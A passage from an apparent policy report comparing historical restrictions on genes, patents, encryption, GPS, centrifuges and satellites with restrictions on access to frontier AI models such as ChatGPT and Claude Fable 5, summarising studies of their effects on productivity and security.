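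Secrecy also kept some products from customers. The catalogues that Du Pont, a large chemical company, issued in 1944 and 1946 included about 10% of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents but almost none of those from secret patents. By 1949 there was no clear difference.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Early evidence on AI services comes from Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks from 1 April 2023 because of privacy concerns. Programmers in neighbouring countries kept their access, and the authority's reasons were unrelated to Italian programmers' productivity.

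Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the block and four after it. The block had no clear effect on overall output, but Italian users resolved fewer reported problems in their projects.

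Kreitmeir and Raschky classified users by the age of their GitHub accounts, a rough measure of experience. Less experienced users became more productive. In the first two working days they were about 10% more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took them a long time to correct, but admit that it may just have been a distraction.

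The first version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported a more dramatic result: output fell by about 50% for two working days and then recovered. That figure covered only software releases, which are rare, by users who listed an employer or other organisation. Broader measures of activity showed no significant fall. The 2024 version replaced this one, so the 50% figure is no longer a good estimate.

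By contrast, *Beyond Code* (2025), by Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, estimates that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% in the first week of the same block. The two studies measure output differently, and together they suggest that any loss was small enough for the result to depend heavily on the choice of measure.

Italians could easily find alternatives. The rival chatbots Claude and Bard still worked, as did GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant based on OpenAI's technology. People could also get round the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. On the first working day, Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a Google index that runs from 0 to 100. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9% over the week.

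Searches don't show how many people got back into ChatGPT, and many employers forbid such tools on work computers. But every successful workaround makes the block appear less harmful than it would have been if everyone had obeyed it, so *Beyond Code* covers only the first week.

### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Users needed an IP address and phone number from a permitted country to open an account. China also had its own restrictions. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) examined whether scientists in these countries used ChatGPT anyway.

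Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve". Researchers had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts, the summaries at the start of scientific papers, and trained a program to recognise the polished versions. They then ran the program on preprints, which are papers that scientists post online, usually before a journal publishes them.

By August 2023 the program detected ChatGPT use in about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with official access. Scientists in China had few legal alternatives at the time, since the Chinese company Baidu did not open its Ernie Bot to the general public until the end of that month. Even in ChatGPT's first ten weeks, use was not significantly lower in the restricted countries. People there could buy ready-made accounts and foreign phone numbers, or pay a middleman to pass on their requests.

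This is the weakest natural experiment of the group, because the restricted countries were not chosen at random. Scientists who have to publish in a foreign language have more use for ChatGPT, so use in China might have been even higher without the restrictions. To allow for this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still about two percentage points higher in the restricted countries over the whole study period. But China differs from countries such as South Korea in many other ways. The restrictions failed to keep use low, but they may still have reduced it.

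The program also can't detect everything scientists do with ChatGPT, and it wrongly flagged between 2% and 4.5% of preprints from before the service existed. Polishing an abstract takes only one short request, which is easy to send through a borrowed account. Running an AI agent all day would probably be harder to hide. In July 2024 OpenAI tightened its blocking after repeatedly detecting traffic from China to its API.

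### Programmers who lost Claude Fable 5

The US directive of June 2026 created a natural experiment with a frontier model. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes the directive as the first use of export controls against access to a running model. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 programmers who had used Claude Fable 5 in the three days before Anthropic took it offline, and compared them with 8,908 programmers who used the older Claude Opus 4.8 and never used Fable 5.

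Hua counted pull requests (proposed code changes). Anthropic's programming tool normally records which model helped write a change, so Hua could see how quickly people switched models.

| Period in 2026 | Share of the 297 programmers' pull requests that named Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| 9–12 June, before the shutdown | 82% |
| During the 19-day shutdown | Under 1% |
| 2–15 July, after access returned | 27% |

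During the shutdown, about three-quarters of the programmers' pull requests named Opus 4.8, which had scored 11 percentage points lower than Fable 5 on a standard programming test. But the programmers' work barely changed. The share of pull requests that went into the finished code within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available. The plausible range runs from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so the true effect could be zero. The programmers also opened slightly more pull requests a day during the shutdown than before Fable 5's release.

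Hua thinks people mostly give AI models tasks that the older model could already do. The low share in July fits this explanation, though Fable 5's stricter safeguards may also have put some programmers off.

Hua's measure had little room to rise, because about 93% of these programmers' pull requests were already being merged within a week before Fable 5. In a sample of about 2,000, programmers had approved their own changes in 95% of cases, so the merge rate mostly shows that they were satisfied with their own work. A better model might have improved the code or saved time without changing that rate. Most of the programmers also had only three days to learn what Fable 5 could do.

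The study is also limited to ordinary programming, so it can't show whether the shutdown hindered any attackers.

### How closely these cases resemble a frontier model

Restrictions on genes and mice reduced later research by a fifth or more, while programmers who lost access to ChatGPT or Fable 5 kept working almost as before. Much of the difference is probably because the programmers had substitutes. They could switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 the same day, whereas a scientist who studies Huntington's disease needs one particular gene.

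| Case | How it resembles a frontier model | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Celera's genes | A company sold early access to information that others would soon publish | Academics could study the data freely |
| Engineered mice | The owner's terms limited what researchers could do with a tool | Each kind of mouse is useful only in a few fields |
| Secret patents | The owner could use an invention internally but not sell it | Public use of a hosted model shows rivals what is possible |
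| ChatGPT | People used a leading AI model on the developer's servers | The rules depended on location, and anyone elsewhere could sign up |
| Fable 5 | It was a frontier model | The shutdown was short, and a similar model stayed on sale |

The older studies are therefore a better guide for people who need one particular model, such as safety researchers who study its inner workings or companies that want to build on its weights, while the AI studies are more relevant to people who just want a task done. None of the studies covers the situation of a software company outside Project Glasswing in early April, when no model on sale could write exploits nearly as well as Mythos Preview.

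Whether people could get round a restriction depended on how it worked. The blocks on ChatGPT checked location, which a VPN can disguise. Nobody could use a VPN to reach Fable 5 in June, because Anthropic had switched it off everywhere. Vetted access falls between these cases, because an outsider could get in, but only with help from someone with approved access. A developer can watch fifty organisations closely, but as it admits thousands, a trade in borrowed accounts like the one Chinese scientists used becomes more likely.

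The AI studies are too short to show whether restrictions have lasting effects. Kreitmeir and Raschky observed four working days of a block, and Hua observed 19 days. Williams could measure the lasting harm from Celera's restrictions only by following the genes for years after they became freely available. A comparable study of AI would have to track which research projects went ahead, changed direction or never started because of who had access to a model.

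## Encryption and GPS: controls on software and on a service

During the 1990s the US government restricted two technologies for years at a time. One was encryption software, which people could copy and run themselves, as they can with an open-weight model. The other was the Global Positioning System (GPS), a satellite service. The government gave the public a worse version of it than it gave its own forces, as an AI developer can with a model it hosts.

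Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, observes that export controls have worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. The encryption controls are a famous example, though they probably achieved more than they get credit for.

### Limits on the length of a key

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. A key of 40 bits (binary digits) is one of about 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible numbers. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try.

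US law classed encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a State Department licence to sell them abroad. From 1992, ordinary software with keys of 40 bits or fewer could go through a much easier process. Computers use separate, longer keys to agree on a secret key over an open line, and the rules capped those at 512 bits. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Research Council, 1996) found no analysis to support the 40-bit limit and described it as most likely a political compromise.

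In summer 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break a 40-bit message from Netscape's web browser in eight days. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same with one $83,000 graphics computer. It tested about 830,000 keys a second, so it could have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days. Finding a 56-bit key could have taken the same machine 2,750 years, and no computer could break a 128-bit key.

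According to the National Research Council, the government wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption products, so that its agencies could keep reading foreign communications, and to keep some influence over what companies built. It did not expect to stop encryption permanently, and senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose much of their ability to read foreign communications in the long run.

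The rules also favoured some customers. Banks and the foreign offices of American companies could usually get stronger encryption for their own communications. This resembles vetted access to an AI model, except that officials mostly approved types of organisation and didn't monitor what each one did with the product.

### PGP

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, and the US Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for about three years on suspicion of breaking the arms export rules.

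Zimmermann responded by publishing PGP's source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a printed book. Officials had ruled in 1994 that anyone could export a textbook containing complete encryption programs, but needed a licence to export the same programs on a computer disk. A reader abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the software. In January 1996 the government closed the investigation without charging Zimmermann.

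The government kept its main restrictions for another four years, so AIChief's *Cyber export control a history of failure from encryption to Mythos* gives the case too much credit when it describes it as a pivotal victory that led to the encryption billions of people now use in Signal and WhatsApp. But PGP does show that a licensing rule can do little about software people already have, because one copy abroad was enough to make any number of others.

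Published model weights behave the same way, although Khawam (2026) thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints (*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

The parallel with PGP is weaker before publication, because one programmer could write PGP from mathematics that was already public, whereas few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. PGP also ran on a home computer, while a large open-weight model needs expensive chips. A model also loses its relative value sooner. Good encryption can stay secure for decades, but an attacker with last year's model may face defenders with a much better one.

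### Weak browsers at home

The controls did not apply to sales within the United States, but they weakened the software Americans used. Netscape sold its browser with 128-bit encryption in American and Canadian shops, but limited the version it offered over the internet to 40 bits because foreigners could download it. Downloading was more convenient than buying a boxed copy, and the weak version became much more common in the United States than the strong one.

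Microsoft planned to ship Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace the module, but the National Research Council expected that many would not. Writing a second version of a program was fairly cheap, but marketing and supporting it cost much more. American technology companies also made about half their sales abroad, so many of them had good reason to sell one product with weak encryption everywhere.

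Something similar happened in June 2026, when Anthropic took two models offline for everyone because it could not tell which customers were foreign nationals. In both cases a rule about foreigners also hurt Americans because the company had no easy way to separate the two groups. The problem is easier to solve for a hosted model than for a downloaded browser. A developer that can check who holds each account can run one model with different safeguards for different accounts, as Anthropic does with Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted users.

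### Foreign substitutes

Foreign companies had a chance to sell encryption products that American companies could not. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues searched the web, trade publications and earlier surveys for encryption products from outside the United States (*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, 1999).

| Outside the United States | December 1997 | May 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption products | 656 | 805 |
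| Countries that made them | 29 | 35 |
| Companies that made or distributed them | 474 | 512 |

Britain made the most products (139), followed by Germany (104). At least 167 of the 805 products used algorithms that Hoffman and colleagues classed as strong, meaning they supported keys longer than the common 56-bit standard. The team also bought or downloaded some of the products over the years and judged them comparable in quality, on average, to American ones.

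Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that opposed the controls, paid for part of the survey. A count of products is also weak evidence of how many people used them. When the National Research Council examined an earlier version of the survey, which also covered American products, the compilers had brochures for all of the more than 800 products listed but physical copies of fewer than a tenth. Some of the foreign products had obvious weaknesses. One British program accepted a single-character key, which anyone could guess. Some American products were weak too. An amateur reviewer with common programming tools took less than two hours to open files protected by four of eight popular American programs.

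The growth of the German company Brokat is better evidence that the controls helped foreign competitors. Hoffman and colleagues quote a 1998 report by a US government advisory group, which found that Brokat entered the market by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Within about four years it had 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, so American companies also lost sales of other banking software.

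Brokat's customers could keep their American browsers. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a similar fix that sent a weak browser's traffic through a separate program with 128-bit encryption. A substitute can therefore be an addition that repairs a restricted product, which is much easier to build than a rival product. Similarly, customers can add their own software to a weaker AI model to get more out of it, though such software can't always make it as capable as a stronger model.

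### Whether the controls bought time

Despite these substitutes, there is a serious case that the controls worked for a time. The National Research Council accepted in 1996 that they had slowed the spread of encryption around the world. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and the rules clearly limited the encryption they could sell abroad. Very few foreign companies offered ordinary software with encryption built in. People could download separate encryption programs, but these were less convenient, so fewer people used them.

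Opponents also thought the controls were effective. *Cryptography and Liberty 1999*, a survey by the civil liberties coalition GILC, called them "the most powerful obstacle to the development and free flow of encryption".

Few people used strong encryption even in the United States, where anyone could legally buy it. Much of the low use abroad might therefore have happened without the controls, because most people weren't yet worried about computer security. But the United States is an imperfect comparison, since the export rules had weakened popular products there too. The Council thought that indifference and the controls had probably both kept use low, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

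The evidence is clearer for mass-market products than for overall use. Americans could buy a browser with 128-bit encryption by early 1996, but the US government did not broadly allow exports of such products until January 2000. Most foreign customers therefore waited about four years longer for strong encryption in an ordinary American browser, although they could add a product like Baltimore's sooner.

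The controls had the least effect on the most important targets, the major powers, which used their own practically unbreakable encryption. Small companies and poorer governments were more likely to depend on commercial products, so American agencies probably kept some useful sources of intelligence. The weak encryption that made this possible also left many harmless people poorly protected against everyone else.

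In Commey's model, a restriction likewise mostly delays people who have few substitutes. Someone who lacked encryption was usually just less secure, but a casual attacker who lacks an AI model that can write exploits may be unable to commit the crime. A delay of the same length could therefore do more good with AI than it did with encryption. However, the delay for frontier models has been shorter than four years. The open-weight GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview in less than five months.

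### The relaxation of 1999–2000

In late 1996 the government moved control of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* explains that companies could then export 56-bit software if they submitted a plan to develop products with key recovery, which lets someone other than the user retrieve the key. This requirement gave foreign competitors another selling point. According to an advisory report quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, foreign customers' own governments and local security companies often told them that all American products had a back door for US officials.

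By 1999 the controls also faced opposition in Congress and the courts. A Senate committee approved the PROTECT Act, one of several encryption bills described in the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In May a federal appeals court ruled that the controls violated the free speech of Daniel Bernstein, a professor who wanted to post encryption code on his website. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case.

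The government announced a looser policy on 16 September 1999 and published the rules on 14 January 2000. According to the Commerce Department's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), officials still reviewed a product before its sale, companies still reported exports afterwards, and the government could still examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern.

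The free-speech argument may not help AI developers as much. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Printing the weights would also be impractical. At 1,000 numbers a page, those of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would fill about 405 million pages, so a developer could hardly publish them as a book, as Zimmermann did with his source code.

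### FREAK and Logjam

After 2000 many web servers kept accepting the old export-grade keys so that old software could still connect. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK that exploited this. When a browser opens a secure connection, it and the server first agree on a type of encryption. An attacker who controlled a point between them could secretly ask the server for export-grade encryption, and a faulty browser would accept the resulting 512-bit key. The attacker could then break the key and read or change the traffic.

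Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) put the cost of the attack at about $100. Researchers used it to insert their own content into the National Security Agency's public website, but they did not get into the agency's internal network. Virus Bulletin thought FREAK would suit government spies better than ordinary criminals because the attacker had to intercept the victim's connection.

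Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet every day to count the servers at risk. About a week after the announcement, their list of vulnerable sites still included the websites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

In May, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) announced Logjam, a related attack on a different method of agreeing a key. Breaking these keys took especially little computing because so many servers used the same large prime number. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2019), the team's later paper, reports that after a week of preparatory computing on one prime, an attacker could break each connection that used it in about 70 seconds. Of the vulnerable popular sites, 92% used one of two primes.

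| Servers that accepted export-grade keys in 2015 | FREAK, 3 March | FREAK, about a week later | Logjam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure sites among the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| All secure sites with certificates that browsers trusted | 36.7% | 6.5% | 3.4% |

These percentages measure the share of sites that were exposed, and the number of actual attacks is unknown. Programmers and site owners share the blame, since they had 15 years to remove the weak settings. But the settings existed only because of the export rules, and an attacker from any country could exploit them.

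Restricting an AI model would not leave behind the same kind of flaw. FREAK and Logjam worked because a secure server could still switch to weak encryption, but an old, weak model does not make a newer one less capable. A developer can also retire an outdated model on its own servers. Restriction poses a more indirect lasting risk, because software makers who can't use the best model may leave flaws in products that people keep for decades.

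### A deliberate error in the GPS signal

GPS satellites broadcast the time and their positions. A receiver calculates its distance from each satellite using the signal's travel time, then combines several distances to find its location. Anyone can use the civilian signal, but only receivers with the right keys can use the encrypted military one.

On 25 March 1990 the US government began to degrade the civilian GPS signal through a feature called Selective Availability. It varied the satellites' clocks and altered their orbital data in a coded way that authorised military receivers could undo. Radio waves travel about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a clock error of 80 billionths of a second makes a satellite seem about 24 metres nearer or farther than it is.

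The deliberate GPS error was typically 24 metres, according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995). Other errors, mainly from the upper atmosphere, came to about 8.1 metres. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total was √(24² + 8.1²), or about 25 metres. The Council doubled this to allow for the satellites' typical positions in the sky, then doubled it again to get the distance within which 95% of readings would fall, about 100 metres. Without the deliberate error, the same calculation gives about 32 metres.

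| Signal | Error in 95% of readings |
|---|---|
| Civilian, with Selective Availability | 100 metres |
| Civilian, without it | About 30 metres |
| Military | 21 metres |
| Civilian, with the best differential correction | About 1 metre |

Selective Availability added error to the civilian GPS signal to keep accurate navigation from America's enemies. The government turned it off in September 1990, as US forces prepared for the Gulf War. Air & Space Forces Magazine explained in April 1996 that many soldiers had commercial receivers, which could not remove the error. The government restored it on 1 July 1991, after the war.

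### How civilians removed the error

Differential correction uses a receiver at a precisely known location. Suppose a harbour station is 20,000,000 metres from a satellite, but the signal gives a distance of 20,000,060 metres. The station broadcasts a correction of 60 metres. A nearby ship receives the same signal with almost the same error, so it subtracts 60 metres from its own reading. This also removes most of the error caused by the atmosphere, which is why a corrected civilian receiver could be more accurate than an ordinary military one.

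The station had to keep updating its corrections because the deliberate error kept changing, with a typical acceleration of 0.004 metres per second squared. At that acceleration, the error grows by ½ × 0.004 × t² metres in t seconds. To keep it below 0.2 metres, the station had to send a new correction every ten seconds. Without Selective Availability, it could have sent them about a hundred times less often.

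The Defense Department still thought degrading the civilian signal was useful. It argued that enemies would probably use the signal uncorrected, since differential correction took more skill and effort, and that US forces could jam or destroy local correction stations. The National Research Council replied that anyone who could operate GPS-guided weapons could also manage differential correction. A station was cheap and small, took less than an hour to install, and could send signals that were hard to detect. Russia's satellite system, GLONASS, also offered an undegraded signal.

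The Council had the better argument about capable enemies. Selective Availability could still hinder less skilled ones, but an error of 100 metres would not stop someone who wanted to terrorise a city. Selective Availability therefore usefully restrained only the few enemies who needed a precise hit and could build or buy a guided weapon, but could not add a correction signal.

Civilians paid for this limited benefit. A receiver with differential correction cost several hundred dollars more than an ordinary one, and private correction services charged fees. *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, which the US government prepared in 2000, says that car navigation could be off by one or two blocks. Meanwhile, the Coast Guard and the Federal Aviation Administration were spending money on networks to correct the errors that another part of the government was adding to the signal.

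### Why the degradation ended

In 1995 the National Research Council recommended immediately turning off Selective Availability, the deliberate error in civilian GPS signals, and relying on jamming in war zones instead. In 1996 President Bill Clinton promised to end the error by 2006, and on 1 May 2000 he announced that it would stop that night.

Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, cited assessments that ending the degradation of GPS signals would have minimal impact on national security. The military had also shown that it could block GPS in one region without affecting the rest of the world. The official *GPS & Selective Availability Q&A* adds that the growth of differential services had essentially eliminated the advantage the degradation once gave. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)*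 (2000) reports that GPS had more than four million users by then, and that their existing receivers became up to ten times more accurate overnight at no cost.

### How far GPS resembles hosted AI

The owner of a hosted model can also give different people different versions of the service, and can improve or worsen the public version immediately without changing anyone's equipment. A developer can block particular users or requests while leaving everyone else with the full service, which is roughly equivalent to the move to regional jamming.

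An AI developer receives every request, so it has much finer control over access than the GPS operators had. GPS satellites broadcast to everyone and receive nothing from users, so the government couldn't tell who was using the civilian signal or deny it to one person.

Differential correction has no close equivalent for a hosted model either. It worked because the signal still contained the accurate information, and the added error was nearly the same for everyone nearby. When a developer sends a risky request to a weaker model, the user receives no answer from the stronger model and so has nothing to correct. Users can try to trick the safeguards or turn to another model, but neither is as reliable as subtracting a known error.

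The closest parallel with AI may be the effect on allies. A study for Congress found that Selective Availability made foreigners doubt America's commitment to GPS, as Lopez reported for the aviation news service Flightglobal. The National Research Council had hoped that ending it might discourage other countries from building rival systems, but the European Union went on to build Galileo. Clinton's decision left the feature on the satellites, so a later president could have turned it on again. The government didn't decide to stop buying satellites with the feature until 2007, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007). An AI developer can't easily give foreign customers a comparable guarantee, because whoever runs a hosted model can always switch it off.

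## Centrifuges, satellites and AI chips: controls on equipment

Controls on encryption software failed partly because anyone abroad with one copy could make more. Machines spread more slowly because someone has to build each one, often with special materials, precise tools and experienced workers. A government that controls these inputs might delay a technology's spread for longer. The United States has tried this with gas centrifuges, communications satellites and AI chips.

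### Why uranium enrichment looked controllable

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. Enrichment means raising that share, to about 90% for a weapon. Until the 1960s countries did this mainly by gaseous diffusion, pumping uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. The plants were so large and used so much electricity that only countries with big nuclear programmes could build them. Other countries had to buy enriched uranium from the United States or the Soviet Union, which gave the sellers some influence over what the buyers did.

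A gas centrifuge does the same job by spinning the gas at high speed in a narrow tube. Heavier molecules collect near the wall and lighter ones near the centre. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers link many in a chain called a cascade.

In a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes how the centrifuge design spread. Soviet scientists perfected the basic machine in 1953 with the help of captured Germans and Austrians. One of the captives, Gernot Zippe, later rebuilt it in the United States, and the American government published his reports between 1958 and 1960. In 1960 John McCone, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, warned that a centrifuge plant would be hard to detect because it would need little power and could be housed in a simple building.

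The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation Risk* includes a report in which a commission contractor concluded that even a fairly undeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, though it would need foreign help to do so quickly. The US government classified further centrifuge research and persuaded its allies to do the same. By then Zippe's reports were circulating around the world, and within a decade nine countries had working programmes.

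### Kemp's study of centrifuge programmes

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, concluded that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled goods. In his chapter in Sokolski's book, he reports that of the 20 countries that acquired centrifuges, 17 started with simple machines that export controls hardly affect, and 14 developed them far enough to make weapons material without foreign assistance. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 13 rather than 14.

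The independent programmes with known dates took an average of 25 months, typically give or take 11, to develop a centrifuge ready for mass production. The American and British teams of the early 1960s took about 15 months, each with no more than 15 technical staff and tools like those in a college workshop today. Australia took almost six years to get a working cascade, the slowest on record, but its team never had more than six people.

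Producing the machines is a larger but easier job. About 5,000 basic centrifuges can make 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, roughly enough for one early type of bomb. A workshop making 20 a day would finish them in 250 working days, and Kemp thinks 15 to 30 people could do it. Britain hired unskilled workers, including milkmen, to make parts for its first pilot plant. A German company offered a similar machine for $1,800 in 2012 dollars, so 5,000 would cost about $9 million, excluding the building, pipes and control systems.

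Export controls cover finished centrifuge rotor tubes and the special power supplies that drive the motors. But a country can make the tubes itself from uncontrolled material, and the British powered their first centrifuges with hi-fi amplifiers.

Kemp also thinks people exaggerate the importance of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who stole centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in 1975 and later sold them to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The stolen design was incomplete and very hard to build, and Kemp believes it probably slowed Pakistan down. Dealing with Khan exposed his customers, because intelligence agencies were watching him. By contrast, the United States learned of the Soviet centrifuge plants only about 34 years after the first large one opened.

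The 25-month average measures the time to a good centrifuge rather than to a bomb. Many of the independent programmes were also in industrial countries such as Japan, Italy and Sweden, so Kemp's conclusion about developing countries is partly an extrapolation. Iran started work on centrifuges in the mid-1980s and did not begin enriching uranium at its Natanz plant until 2006. Khan's difficult design may explain much of that delay, but Iran also had to buy many of its parts secretly, and export controls are partly meant to make such purchases slow and risky.

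Kemp accepts that some countries lack the organisation to succeed. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said that Libya, and possibly Iraq, had been held back by their own political and bureaucratic institutions, and that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he would keep the controls because they also limit the spread of better centrifuges and other routes to a bomb.

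### Why so few countries have nuclear weapons

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and all nine are among Kemp's 20. South Africa, also on his list, built weapons and gave them up. The other ten never had any, although most could probably have made the material. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*

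Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored the idea of a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen of them launched one, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. A lack of equipment may have discouraged some of the 14 that never launched one, but it can't explain why Sweden or Australia stopped after building centrifuges.

Kemp told MIT News that most capable states seem satisfied knowing they could build a nuclear weapon. They value their trade and security ties with countries that oppose the spread of nuclear weapons, and many see forgoing these weapons as part of being a responsible country. The United States also pressured Taiwan and South Korea, which depended on its protection, into abandoning weapons programmes, but Pakistan and Iran, which had less to lose, resisted similar pressure.

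Nearly all countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires states without nuclear weapons to accept international inspections. Sceptics argue that the treaty merely attracts governments that didn't want the bomb. CSIS grants that nobody can observe a world without the treaty, but argues that inspections have exposed some secret work and probably deterred more. Iraq is a difficult case for this argument, because its secret programme turned out in 1991 to be perhaps less than a year from a first test. The inspection agency then gained stronger powers to look for undeclared sites.

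The sceptics' argument fits a country like Sweden better than it fits states that joined the treaty and then cheated. Both sides agree that most governments have chosen not to build weapons they could build. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* estimates that about two dozen countries keep some nuclear ability in reserve. Supply controls probably mattered most before the 1970s, when enrichment was still hard, and they gave diplomats time to try to dissuade the countries that wanted a bomb.

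### Communications satellites as munitions

Communications satellites are much harder to build than basic centrifuges, and in the 1990s American companies made most of the commercial ones. According to The Space Review, the State Department controlled satellite exports as munitions until the early 1990s, and the Commerce Department later licensed them as goods with both civilian and military uses.

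Congress returned the licensing of satellite exports to the State Department from 15 March 1999. It did so because satellite makers that launched on Chinese rockets had helped Chinese engineers investigate failed launches, and the same knowledge could improve missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), a congressional committee concluded that two decades of Chinese technology purchases and acquisitions had harmed American security. Hughes and Boeing later agreed to a civil penalty of $32 million.

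The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) affected foreign companies as well as American ones. Milbank's *ITAR Reform a Work in Progress* explains that any foreign product containing an ITAR-controlled part also came under the rules. A French company that used one such part in a satellite needed American permission to send the whole satellite to China for launch. This gave the US government influence over foreign satellites, but also gave foreign makers a reason to stop buying American parts.

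American companies soon lost a large part of the market. Estimates of the loss come from Mowry (2000, in the industry column *Common Ground*), CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free*, and Freethink's *Why the U.S. government treated satellites and machine guns as the same*.

| Source | American share before the change | American share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mowry | 75% of contracts for large commercial satellites, 1995–1999 | 38%, January–July 2000 |
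| Freethink | About 80% of orders, late 1990s | About 50%, 2000 |
| CSIS | 63% of satellite manufacturing, 1996–1998 | 41%, 2002–2005 |

Mowry's figures are the most dramatic but the least reliable. Customers order few large satellites in seven months, so a handful of contracts can change the percentages a lot. The whole market also shrank after 1998, when manufacturers worldwide earned $11.8 billion.

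The Space Review argues that export rules were only part of the cause. It estimates that American manufacturers lost between $2.5 billion and $6 billion from 1999 to about 2005, mainly because of ITAR. The estimate is based partly on conversations with satellite executives, who had an interest in blaming the rule. The manufacturers lost Chinese customers and perhaps three to six contracts elsewhere. Spread over six years, the loss is at most $1 billion a year, or about 8% of worldwide revenue in 1998. The American share fell by at least 22 percentage points on every estimate in the table, so ITAR probably explains less than half of the fall.

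### Satellites without American parts

The French company Alcatel announced in the early 2000s that it would build an "ITAR-free" satellite. Its share of the market rose from around 10% in 1998 to more than 20% in 2004. Its successor, Thales Alenia Space, sold satellites that customers could launch on China's Long March rockets, including one for the Indonesian company Indosat that was due to launch in 2009. Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) also quotes an executive at the supplier Com Dev, who said his company had bought much less from the United States since the change because licences took too long.

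CSIS notes that critics of ITAR relied mainly on the fall in American market share and the appearance of "ITAR-free" satellites. Neither can show how much foreign companies would have grown without ITAR. European governments had long wanted a space industry that didn't depend on the United States, and Alcatel's customers may have cared more about price than about where the parts came from. The new satellites also weren't always free of controlled parts. In 2013 the American supplier Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million to settle charges that it had exported controlled electronics, some for satellites sold as ITAR-free, without the right licences.

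The rule failed to keep Western satellites off Chinese rockets once a European company could supply the satellites. It may still have done what Congress mainly wanted, which was to stop American engineers from teaching China about rockets, but nobody has measured that effect.

In May 2011, State and Defense department officials told Congress that most communications satellites could, under certain conditions, leave the munitions list without threatening national security (reported in Via Satellite's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry*, 2011). The two departments published the full study as *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012). Congress then changed the law, and from November 2014 the Commerce Department again licensed most commercial satellites, though the ban on sales to China remained. By then the largest American satellite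 makers, which already sold fighter jets and missiles under the munitions-list rules (ITAR), had adapted to those rules.

### American controls on AI chips

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Since October 2022 the US government has tried to keep the most capable chips, and the machines that make them, out of China.

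| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to sell China the best AI chips and many chipmaking machines |
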